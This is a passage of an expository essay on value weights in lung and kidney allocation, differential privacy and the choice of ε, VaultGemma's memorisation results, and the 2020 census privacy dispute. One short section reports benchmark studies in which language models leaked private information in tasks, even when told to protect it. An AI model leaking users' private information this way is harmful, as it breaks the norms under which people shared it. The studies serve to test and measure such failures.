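|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous lung score | 67% | 73.3 | 58.3 | A |
| Hospital professionals | 56% | 68 | 61 | A |
| Equal weights | 50% | 65 | 62.5 | A |
| General public | 36% | 58 | 66 | B |

OPTN chose equal weights for urgency and survival. Its new score, which took effect in March 2023, has a maximum of 100 points and also includes several other attributes. The next table shows the weights from the survey, with each group of participants counting equally, alongside the original and current weights.

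| Attribute | Closest ground | Survey | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | Need | 18% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | Benefit | 19% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match harder to find | Equal entitlement | 18% | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 | Mixed | 22% | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having donated an organ | Merit | 11% | 5% | 4.72% |
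| Closeness to the donor | None | 10% | 10% | 15% |

OPTN gives weight to a patient's closeness to the donor but not to waiting time. Living near a hospital doesn't strengthen anyone's moral claim, but OPTN includes closeness because short journeys cost less and are less likely to go wrong.

OPTN's (2021) briefing paper on the score explained how a committee of specialists and patient representatives chose the weights. Once the goal was clear, the committee could use evidence to set some of them. It wanted patients with different blood types to have similar chances of a transplant, and simulations suggested that a weight of about 5% for blood type would do most to equalise them. With a weight above 10%, patients whose blood types were easier to match would have been worse off. For children, the simulations showed little further gain from a weight above 20%.

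The weight for previous donors was more of a value judgement. The survey results supported a weight of 11% or 12%, but the committee chose 5%, because a higher weight would have taken points from other attributes and previous donors very rarely need a lung.

In simulations, equal weights for urgency and survival also produced the highest combined survival before and after a transplant. This supports equal weights only if the score should maximise that total. Someone who thinks the sickest patient should come first could accept the result and still want the old weights.

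### Scales behind the weights

Two attributes with equal weights do not necessarily have equal influence, because the designer also has to choose how to convert each one into points. In the original score, someone likely to live for two and a half of the five years after a transplant received half the points for that attribute, 12.5 out of 25. The formula for urgency was steeper:

points = 25 × (25^(1 − t/365) − 1)/24

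Here t is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. A patient expected to live half the year received 4.2 points, while one on the point of death received 25. The formula therefore gave the sickest patients a large advantage but distinguished much less between moderately ill ones, which the weights alone do not show.

The recent revision shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly allocating lungs outside the official order. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the rise correlated with the introduction of the new score. In November the board raised the weight for closeness from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure, hoping that shorter journeys would make the official order easier to follow.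 The change took effect in May 2026 and will expire after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent.

All the other weights fell by the same proportion, so two patients at the same distance from the donor keep their order. Under the old formulas, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor received about 1.3 points fewer than an identical patient 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points, about seven times as large. The weight rose by only half, and the rest of the increase came from the board's new scale.

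The committee of lung specialists unanimously opposed the change, according to a Lung Transplant Foundation letter (2026) supported by 17 other patient groups. The letter cites modelling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. It also says that the problem of lungs going to patients out of order had largely resolved itself. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two transplant doctors in Florida warned that older patients with scarred lungs often depend on distant donors.

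Part of this dispute is factual. More data could show whether the score caused lungs to go to patients out of order and whether shorter journeys reduce the problem. The original score also seemed to work in other respects, since *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) found early evidence of more transplants and fewer deaths among people waiting. But if the revision makes allocation more orderly and also causes some extra deaths, people will still have to decide how many extra deaths would be too many.

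### Weights from public judgements

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive a complete set of weights from the public's judgements. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors with other patients. An algorithm searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often has to choose between several that allow the same number.

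The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which patient characteristics should affect priority for a kidney. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. The researchers then described eight patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should get the kidney.

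A statistical model turned the 8,092 choices into a score p for each patient, such that

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Patient | Score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drank rarely, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 94.0% |
| 30, drank rarely, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 76.8% |
| 70, drank rarely, otherwise healthy | 0.070 | 56.1% |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 6.4% |

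These are four of the eight patients. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means that about 81% of participants would choose the first patient over the second. It doesn't mean that they thought the first patient's claim was four times as strong. If everyone thought one patient slightly more deserving than another, the gap between their scores in the model would be enormous.

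Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, so the algorithm never gave up a transplant to help a favoured patient. In simulations of five years of matching, it found a kidney for about 62% of patients with or without the scores. But when it used the scores, it matched patients of the most favoured type nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

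The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. Only the order of the patients mattered. This is reassuring if people doubt the exact scores, but it applies only to tie-breaking. In the lung score, where points for different attributes are added together, the exact numbers can decide who comes first.

Participants' reasons are also unclear from their judgements. They cared more about heavy drinking than about cancer in remission. They may have thought that drinkers were partly responsible for their illness, which is an argument from merit, or that drinkers would benefit less from a kidney. A doctor could correct the second belief by showing that these drinkers do just as well after a transplant, but that evidence would not affect the first.

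### Whether the weights only average a disagreement

A critic could say that a society has no single view about who deserves an organ, so such surveys only produce an average that perhaps nobody holds.

The lung survey partly supports this objection. Alcorn found that patients and hospital professionals gave some extreme answers in both directions when they compared urgency with survival, and that these averaged out to moderate ones. OPTN later wrote that most people had considered the two equally important, which is hard to reconcile with Alcorn's description. If half of a group gives urgency 90% of the weight and the other half gives it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone had chosen 50%.

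An average can even produce a ranking that most people reject. Suppose three people give urgency weights of 40%, 40% and 90%. The first two would put patient B first, but the average is about 57%, which puts patient A first. The median is 40%, which would give B the lung. The method of combining people's answers is therefore another parameter.

The kidney study has a related problem. It breaks ties using only the order of its scores, so a 60% majority counts for as much as a 99% one. By those scores, about 60% of participants would choose a 30-year-old who drank heavily over a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if both were otherwise healthy, but the younger patient would win every direct tie between them. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgements conflict and that someone will have to decide how to make social decisions despite this.

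But the organ has to go to someone, and leaving the weights to experts would not remove the disagreement. The lung committee's members also had different preferences, and OPTN (2020) recorded a meeting at which they were to discuss these before repeating the weighting exercise. Unlike averaging, discussion can change minds and reveal that some people had misunderstood the question or the medical facts. The objection is a good reason to describe the resulting weights as a compromise and to publish the spread of answers along with the average, but it doesn't show that the compromise is bad.

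*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) instead preserves the disagreement. It estimates how preferences vary across people, and its algorithm draws a new set of weights from that distribution as it matches patients. The older patient in the example would then win perhaps 40% of the ties. Minority views would have some influence, but two patients with identical records could fare differently because the algorithm drew different weights. Someone who values consistency might prefer a fixed compromise, even one that few people would have chosen.

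## Privacy as a number, and the conceptions of privacy it leaves out

Researchers have written many formulas for fairness and many rules for ranking people's claims, but for privacy in published data, most of them start from one definition, differential privacy, and argue about how to set its parameter. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Dwork also helped devise the similarity-measure definition of fairness.

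Removing names from a dataset gives weak protection, because someone can use other data to recover them. In 2008 two researchers identified Netflix subscribers in a dataset of anonymous film ratings by comparing it with publicly posted ratings. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect a result, and the limit holds whatever else an attacker knows or later learns.

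### The definition

Two datasets are adjacent if they differ only in one person's data. Let M be a method that takes a dataset and produces a result partly at random. In the form that Boston University's *Lecture 2* gives, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is zero, including a person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. The condition also applies with D and D′ swapped, so including the data can make a result less likely by at most the same factor. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 0 the data could not affect the result at all.

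The δ (delta) term allows rare exceptions to that factor. Suppose a method picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. Each person's data affect the result with probability 1/n, so the method satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone. Designers therefore usually want δ to be far smaller than 1/n.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the mid-twentieth century, is the easiest example to work through. Survey researchers wanted honest answers to embarrassing questions, but OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* explains that people often gave evasive ones for fear that someone would use their answers against them. In one version, each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth. On tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. The reported answer is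 true three times in four.

A person whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" with probability 1/4. A reported "yes" is therefore three times as likely from the first person as from the second, and the reverse holds for a reported "no". This ratio is e^ε, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If people answered truthfully nine times in ten, the ratio would be 9 and ε would be about 2.2.

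The researchers can still estimate the share p of people whose true answer is "yes". The expected share of reported "yes" answers is

3p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + p/2

If 350 of 1,000 people report "yes", the estimate of p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. The coin flips alone would make this estimate wrong by about 2 percentage points on average. With 100,000 people, the average error would be about 0.2 points.

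### Adding noise, and adding up ε

Randomised response protects people even from the organisation that collects the answers, because it never learns anyone's true answer. If people trust the organisation with their real answers, it can instead add random noise to the total and publish a much more accurate figure.

One person can change a count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise z to the count, with likelihood proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Adding or removing one person changes the noise needed to produce a given published figure by at most 1, so the likelihood of that figure changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The average size of the noise is 1/ε. At ε = 1.1, the count would be off by about 1 person on average, whereas randomised response with 1,000 people and the same ε would be off by about 22. The more accurate method requires people to trust the organisation, but ε does not reflect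 that requirement.

The noise is the same size for a count of 12 as for a count of 12,000. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10 people, which hardly matters for a city but makes the figure for a small village nearly useless. The noise also has to grow with how much one person can change the result. For total income, a single millionaire could change the figure by a million dollars, so designers often cap each person's contribution.

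Each release weakens privacy further. Suppose a hospital published the same count 100 times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time. Anyone could average the figures and almost certainly recover the true count. The definition accounts for this because the values of ε add up, in this case to 100. An organisation can set a budget for the total and stop answering questions when it runs out. With a budget of 2, for example, it could publish two results at ε = 1, or one at ε = 1 and two less accurate ones at ε = 0.5.

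Adding the ε values gives the worst-case total privacy loss. If each person appears in only one of several counts, such as separate counts for each town, the total is just the largest single ε. When δ is above zero, more careful accounting can also show that the total for a long series of releases is much less than the sum.

### What a value of ε means

Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain politician is among the patients of an addiction clinic, and the clinic publishes some statistics. In the worst case, the reporter already knows every other patient's record and needs to learn only whether the politician's is there too. The reporter's odds start at 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the reporter should multiply these odds by the probability of the published result with the politician's data divided by its probability without them. Differential privacy limits that ratio to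 at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | A suspicion of 1% can rise to | A suspicion of 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

These figures ignore δ. They are also limits, so a real release with ε = 10 may reveal far less than the last row allows. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, explain why large values are hard to compare. One survey about flossing might publish each person's name and habits, while another publishes only the total number of people who floss. If neither adds noise, both have an infinite ε, but most people would mind the first much more. With a little noise, both values would be finite but very large, and the same difference would remain.

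Small values of ε are easier to interpret than large ones. Dwork and colleagues imagine a world of humans and ghosts who live identical lives, except that ghosts have no records in any database. If the total ε is small, nobody can tell from published results whether a particular 50-year-old is a human or a ghost, even after studying that person since birth. This is true whatever the data are about. When ε is large, this reasoning fails, and people have to examine the particular method to judge how much it reveals.

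### The unit protected

So far the unit of protection has been a person, but the designer can choose another. A film service could apply ε = 1 to each viewing or to each customer's whole history. Protecting each viewing would stop anyone from learning much about whether a customer watched one particular film. But if the customer watched ten films of the same kind, the limit for all ten together is 10, and someone who thought the habit 1% likely could become over 99% sure of it. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a taste for pornography, which protecting each viewing separately would not hide.

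Similarly, if the unit is a person and ε is 1, then ε for a household of four is 4. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the whole household was in the data could raise that estimate to as much as 36%. Other organisations apply ε to everything a user does in one day, so their guarantee weakens with each day of use. Readers can learn little from a published ε unless the publisher also names the unit.

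The choice of unit also matters for language models, which sometimes reproduce parts of their training data word for word. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and so leave the much larger original dataset unprotected.

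Training a model normally means adjusting it many times to improve its predictions on batches of text. VaultGemma's developers limited how much each piece of text could affect any adjustment, then added random noise to the total for the batch. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), they made 100,000 adjustments, each using about 518,000 pieces of text, and calculated an overall privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

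The privacy guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted repeated sequences as separate units. Adding the limits for seven copies of a sequence gives 14, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. The same addition gives a limit of 10 for a person's phone number that appears in five different sequences.

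*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if it appears in many, the model can generally provide it. The announcement recommends protecting users instead of sequences when it is clear which data belong to whom. That would be difficult for text from the web, where people write about each other and many pages have no known author.

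VaultGemma's δ is about one in nine billion, and its 13 trillion tokens of training data make roughly 13 billion sequences. A method that published one of those sequences at random would expose any given sequence with a probability below δ, so it would satisfy the stated guarantee. The two published numbers alone would not rule out such a method, although VaultGemma's training works differently and applies noise to every adjustment.

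VaultGemma's developers tested about a million samples of its training text by giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test with 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy, completed 10.9%.

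Both results are consistent with the guarantee. Most of the developers' samples probably appeared only once, while Diwan and colleagues chose text that the per-sequence limit barely protects. They also asked the model for contact details in 200 prompts and twice received information that matched a real person. Google has not published the training data, so they could not tell whether the model had memorised those details.

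The protection greatly reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, scored 40%. The developers describe VaultGemma as roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Protecting all of a user's data at the same ε would usually require more noise or more training data.

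### What the guarantee does not promise

Dwork (2011) tells a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. Her premiums would have risen even if the researchers had never seen her data, so she is worse off because of the finding, not because she took part. Mary also benefits from the study, because it leads her to join a programme to stop smoking.

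Suppose that before the study the insurer put Mary's risk of lung cancer at 1%, and that the study, published with ε = 0.1, shows that 15% of smokers develop it. The insurer's odds have risen by a factor of 17, although e^0.1 is only 1.11. The guarantee still holds, because the insurer would have reached almost the same figure without Mary's record. The guarantee compares the results with and without one person's data, not what people know before and after the study. The two comparisons give the same answer for the reporter at the clinic only because the reporter already knew everything else in the data.

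We could not protect Mary from such inferences and still learn that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy therefore separates facts about a population from facts about one person that do not follow from them, such as whether a particular smoker has cancer. Dwork and colleagues write that the definition has "declared" learning about the population not to be a breach of privacy. That is a reasonable choice for a statistical agency, but some people would choose differently. A shop may use general purchasing patterns to infer that a customer is pregnant without learning anything from her own record in the data behind them, and she may still feel that it has invaded her privacy.

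Dwork and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a government collects identifiable health records without consent, adding noise to the published statistics does not address the collection. Differential privacy also does not restrict what anyone does with the findings. It is unsuited to studying unusual individuals because it is designed to hide whether they are in the data.

### Secrecy, control and context

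One view treats privacy as secrecy, which people lose when others learn what they were hiding. The legal scholar Solove has long criticised American courts for a narrow version of this view, which he calls the "secrecy paradigm" (*Against Privacy Essentialism*, 2026). The Supreme Court has held, for example, that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in rubbish they leave out for collection, even in opaque bags. Differential privacy fits the secrecy conception fairly well, but it hides only what depends on a person's own record. It also protects public facts and secrets equally.

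Others think of privacy as control over information about oneself, a view often associated with the legal scholar Alan Westin. In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar idea, "informational self-determination", to a census law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, the court reasoned that people cannot plan and decide freely if they don't know who knows what about them. A low ε for the published tables will not reassure someone who objects to handing over data for this reason. Randomised response would meet part of the objection, because the organisation never receives the true answers.

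The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a third conception, contextual integrity. On this view, information belongs to a social context, such as medicine or friendship, and each context has norms about how information should flow. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression loses no privacy, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, the same information has gone to the wrong recipient.

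Differential privacy, by contrast, gives the same protection against every recipient. That is one of its main strengths when anyone might read a table, but a designer cannot use ε to specify that a doctor may know something and an employer may not.

If a hospital publishes statistics about its patients at a very low ε, people with different conceptions of privacy could still object.

| Conception | How a person loses privacy | An objection that a lower ε would not answer |
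|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others learn something the person was hiding | Insurers can use the statistics to infer that a known smoker is probably at risk |
| Control | Others collect or use the person's data without their agreement | The hospital never asked patients whether it could use their records |
| Contextual integrity | Information moves in a way that breaks the norms of its context | Patients gave the information for treatment, and the hospital used it to set prices |
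| Being let alone | Others intrude on the person | Staff kept phoning patients at home to complete missing records |

The last conception comes from an 1890 essay by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who were worried about photography and the popular press. In American constitutional law, "privacy" has also had a meaning that has little to do with data: the freedom to make intimate decisions, such as whether to use contraception.

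If two people disagree only about how much a published result may depend on one person's record, they can express their disagreement as different values of ε. One might want 0.5 and the other 5. Changing ε won't resolve a disagreement about whether the hospital should have the data or what it may do with it.

Training a language model with differential privacy protects the training data, but not what a user later tells the model or what an assistant finds in the user's email. Researchers have used contextual integrity to test how models handle such information. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues gave models tasks such as summarising a meeting without revealing something that one attendee should not learn. In contexts where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time.

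*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models were better at saying whether sharing something was acceptable than at acting accordingly when they wrote messages for a user. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases. Much more capable models have since replaced those in both tests, so the rates may no longer apply. The difference between answering and acting is still a good reason to test both. Such tests need an answer key, so they work best for norms that nearly everyone accepts.

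### Whether privacy is essentially contested

*Privacy is an essentially contested concept* (Mulligan, Koopman and Doty, 2016) draws directly on Gallie to argue that disputes about the meaning of privacy are neither an accident nor a defect. Because people can keep contesting the concept, they can adapt it to new technology. For instance, the main concern was being let alone in the nineteenth century and the protection of personal data in the twentieth. Mulligan and her co-authors therefore recommend that designers work out which aspect of privacy is at stake in each case, rather than look for one definition to use everywhere.

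In the conference paper *Privacy*, web science researcher O'Hara (2018) objects that privacy fails Gallie's first condition, that the word must credit a valued achievement, because people do not always value privacy. Solitary confinement provides plenty of it. Most people also balance time alone with time in company, whereas nobody tries to balance justice with injustice.

O'Hara's best example is a country that publishes everyone's tax returns, except those of some well-connected people who manage to keep theirs out. This is wrong, and the country could correct it equally well by publishing the missing returns or by no longer publishing any. But if a country treated some people unjustly, it could not remedy that by treating everyone unjustly. O'Hara concludes that privacy lacks the moral force of a concept like justice.

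O'Hara also thinks that Mulligan, Koopman and Doty get the usual disagreement about privacy backwards. In his view, people who argue about privacy mostly agree about whether someone has it but disagree about whether that is desirable. In arguments about justice, by contrast, people agree that it is good and disagree about what it requires. He would define privacy neutrally, as a state that a person is in with respect to particular observers, and then argue separately about preferences, social norms, law and morality. If the definition includes the word "reasonable", a company that sells its users' data can claim that it has not breached their privacy because it considers the sale reasonable.

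The tax example shows that privacy is not always something people ought to have, but the claim that people usually agree about whether someone has lost privacy seems too strong. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that a suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy when police used a device to follow his movements in public. In 2018, in a case about location data from phones, it held that people do not give up all legal protection of their privacy by going out in public. O'Hara could reply that these cases are about legal protection and not the concept itself. That reply is harder to make about the pregnant customer, because she and the shop can agree about every step of the inference and may still disagree about whether it was a loss of privacy or just a good guess.

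The word "privacy" may be descriptive in some uses and express a complaint in others. Saying that someone alone in a room has privacy states a neutral fact, whereas calling something "an invasion of privacy" criticizes it. Gallie's account fits the critical use much better, and that use is usually the one that matters when people object to a data system.

Solove's own account draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games may have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Solove thinks the same is true of privacy. He groups sixteen related problems into four categories: the collection, processing and dissemination of information, and invasions into people's lives. Differential privacy mainly addresses dissemination, though randomised response also limits collection.

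O'Hara accepts that privacy is a family resemblance concept but denies that this explains the disputes about privacy. Wittgenstein argued that people can agree about what to call a game without having a definition. Solove started by observing that people do not agree about privacy, so he needs another explanation for the disagreement.

In 2024 the legal scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo argued, on more practical grounds, that Solove's approach gives no principled way to decide what counts as a privacy problem. For example, scholars now treat discrimination and manipulation by algorithms as privacy harms. A sceptical court might dismiss a serious harm because someone had called it a privacy issue.

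Solove replied in 2026 that overly narrow definitions do more damage. In one of his examples, the credit agency TransUnion falsely labelled people as terrorists in their credit files. The Supreme Court ruled that people whose files had not yet gone to anyone else could not sue, because it saw no concrete injury without disclosure. Solove argues that inaccurate records are a privacy harm in themselves, because people can lose loans and jobs over them. He sees the word "privacy" as a label for problems similar enough to discuss together, and thinks arguing over what deserves the label distracts from solving them.

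Solove's cases are good evidence against the secrecy conception, but weaker evidence against definitions in general, because a broader definition might have included the false records. Angel and Calo also have a point about design, since an engineer cannot implement an open-ended family of problems and has to choose something definite to measure. Solove's list can still help the engineer see what that choice leaves out. For example, TransUnion could have published its statistics at ε = 0.1 and left the false records uncorrected.

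### How organisations choose ε

Even organisations that use differential privacy have had little guidance on how to set ε. In 2016 Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using it, and found no agreement on how to choose the value. One organisation had a total budget of 0.1, while another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. If the units were comparable, a suspicion of 1% could rise to 1.1% under a budget of 0.1 and to 36% under a budget of 4.

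The methods varied as much as the numbers:

- Some ran simulations to find a value that kept the results accurate enough for their product.
- Some started from an earlier system and chose the value that would give the same accuracy.
- One team estimated how likely an attacker was to identify someone, worked out the protection needed, and only then checked the accuracy. It turned out to have accuracy to spare.
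- The organisation with the budget of 0.1 called it "an arbitrary choice".

Nearly all of the teams put usefulness before privacy, except the one that began from an attack. The ε that was chosen arbitrarily was also the strictest, so a careful process doesn't guarantee a low ε. Interviewees had trouble explaining privacy budgets to their colleagues, who did not see why they had to stop using a dataset when the budget ran out. Theorems persuaded few of these colleagues, but simulations with sliders they could move themselves worked better.

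Dwork and colleagues worried about "privacy theatre", in which a company advertises differential privacy but sets ε so high that it protects almost nothing. In a paper subtitled "Expose your epsilons!", they proposed a public registry where organisations would disclose their settings and the reasons for them.

Researchers launched such a registry in September 2025 and proposed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) host it. The proposal, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), is a NIST draft for public comment. It explains that engineers were already using a few informal lists of other organisations' settings as benchmarks. A public registry would give engineers better information and let regulators compare a new system with existing ones. Taking part would be voluntary.

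In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) developed a version of the registry and filled it with details of 21 real systems. They suggest three levels of disclosure to make it easier for organisations to take part. The lowest requires only basic information, such as the system's name, purpose and sector, so an organisation could join a registry inspired by "Expose your epsilons!" without disclosing its ε or the unit it protects.

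Sixteen practitioners then tried out this version. They considered ε together with the unit, the accuracy of the results, whether the system benefited society and whether it needed differential privacy. They tended to rate systems more highly when more details were available. When they had to design a new system, they looked for similar ones to copy, but disagreed about what made systems similar. Some compared the size of the datasets and others the subject.

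Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, report two worries among the participants. The first is that organisations might stay away from the registry because disclosure takes work and could attract regulators' attention. The second is that popular but poor choices could become the standard. This second worry seems well founded, since some organisations in the 2016 interviews had started from someone else's number. If ten companies use ε = 8, an eleventh can cite all of them, even if none had a good reason for choosing it.

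A registry is more useful for factual questions than for value judgements. Dwork and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the best accuracy any method can achieve at a given ε from uncertainty about how much privacy is worth giving up for that accuracy. Shared records and further research can reduce the first. The second requires a judgement about the purpose as well as the data. Dwork and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably accept a higher ε in a search for a cancer cure than for a less valuable purpose. The 2025 registry was designed for technical practitioners, and Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend adding explanations for policymakers and for the people whose data these systems use.

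## The United States census and the dispute over its privacy setting

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect its 2020 tables. Its choice of ε led to years of public argument, two lawsuits and, in June 2026, a ban on the method. The choice matters because states use these tables to draw voting districts, while residents are legally required to answer the census and federal law forbids the bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers.

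From 1990 to 2010 the bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. The bureau kept the number of swaps secret. In 2010 swapping did not change the total population reported for any census block. A block is the smallest area in the tables, often a city block, and may have only a few residents.

### The reconstruction experiment

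Exact totals can reveal individual figures that nobody has published. In the blog post *An American privacy emergency* (2026), Dwork, John Abowd and five others imagine a county with four beer businesses. The version below adds invented numbers of employees.

| | Brewery | Bottler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Total | 32 | 14 | 46 |

An agency publishes only totals that combine at least two businesses. The publicly owned companies, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, have a total of 21 employees. Adding this to the breweries' total of 32 counts North Bend's brewery twice and South Bend's two businesses once each. Subtracting South Bend's total of 29 therefore leaves twice the number of employees at North Bend's brewery, which must be (32 + 21 − 29)/2 = 12. The other three businesses' figures follow by subtraction.

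Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues tried the same thing on the 2010 census, which counted 308,745,538 people. They had a computer search for individual records that fitted the published tables, and compared the results with the confidential originals. On block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, 46% of the records matched exactly, and 71% matched if age was allowed to be off by a year. The team then used commercial databases to put names to the records. This produced 138 million matches, of which 52 million, or 17% of the population, were correct.

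Outsiders could not have known which 52 million were correct, and most of their guesses would have been wrong. The historical demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper also objected, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), that the experiment had no control group. They simulated people with random ages and sexes and gave them the most common race and ethnicity in their block. About 41% matched a real resident, so chance might explain most of the bureau's 46% match rate.

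Abowd, Adams and colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They reported that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an outsider could verify from the tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect, with ages grouped as in the block tables. In those blocks, 3.4 million people differed in race or ethnicity from most of their neighbours. An attacker with good data on names, addresses and ages could infer the race and ethnicity of these people with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common answer would always be wrong. This is much better evidence than the original 46%, though nobody has shown that an attacker has done this.

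### How the bureau set ε

The 2020 system counted people by characteristics such as race and age at geographic levels from the nation down to the block, and added random noise to these counts. Some of the results were negative or did not add up, so the program adjusted them until they were consistent whole numbers of zero or more. The adjustment introduced a bias, because raising a count of −3 to 0 adds three people to a very small group, and if the total is fixed, they have to come from larger groups.

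The bureau kept a few counts exact: each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of prisons, dormitories and other group quarters of each type in each block. The formal guarantee does not cover these counts. Because leaving a person out would change the state's total by one, the guarantee is defined by comparing the census with one in which that person gave different answers, not one that omits them.

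Between 2019 and 2021 the bureau ran trial versions of the system on the 2010 data and asked data users to examine the results. Many complained that the figures for small towns, tribal areas and minority groups were too inaccurate. The bureau responded by raising ε.

| | ε for people | ε for housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial data, 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Trial data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
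| Published redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The April version was designed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within 5 percentage points of the original count at least 95% of the time in areas with at least 500 people. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested that version in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021) and found that it tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. In June the bureau announced the final setting, which it said would make counts of population, race and ethnicity more accurate. The bureau put usefulness first, as did most of the teams Dwork and colleagues had interviewed in 2016.

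Under the worst-case reading, the final setting guarantees very little. At ε = 17.14, a person's answers could multiply an attacker's odds by almost 28 million. However, the bureau measured privacy loss with a different parameter, ρ (rho), and then converted the result to ε with δ at one in ten billion. For the tables about people, ρ was about 2.56. If an attacker knows everyone else's answers, the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of at most ρ and a standard deviation of at most √(2ρ), or about 2.3. A correct suspicion of 1% would then typically rise to about 12%, but about one time in 40 it would exceed 90%. The setting therefore protects people better than 19.61 suggests, but far less than the values below 1 that theorists usually recommend.

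### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in 2021 to block the new method, but a federal court declined to stop it and the state dropped the case. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report, notes that states across the country then drew their voting districts from the noisy data.

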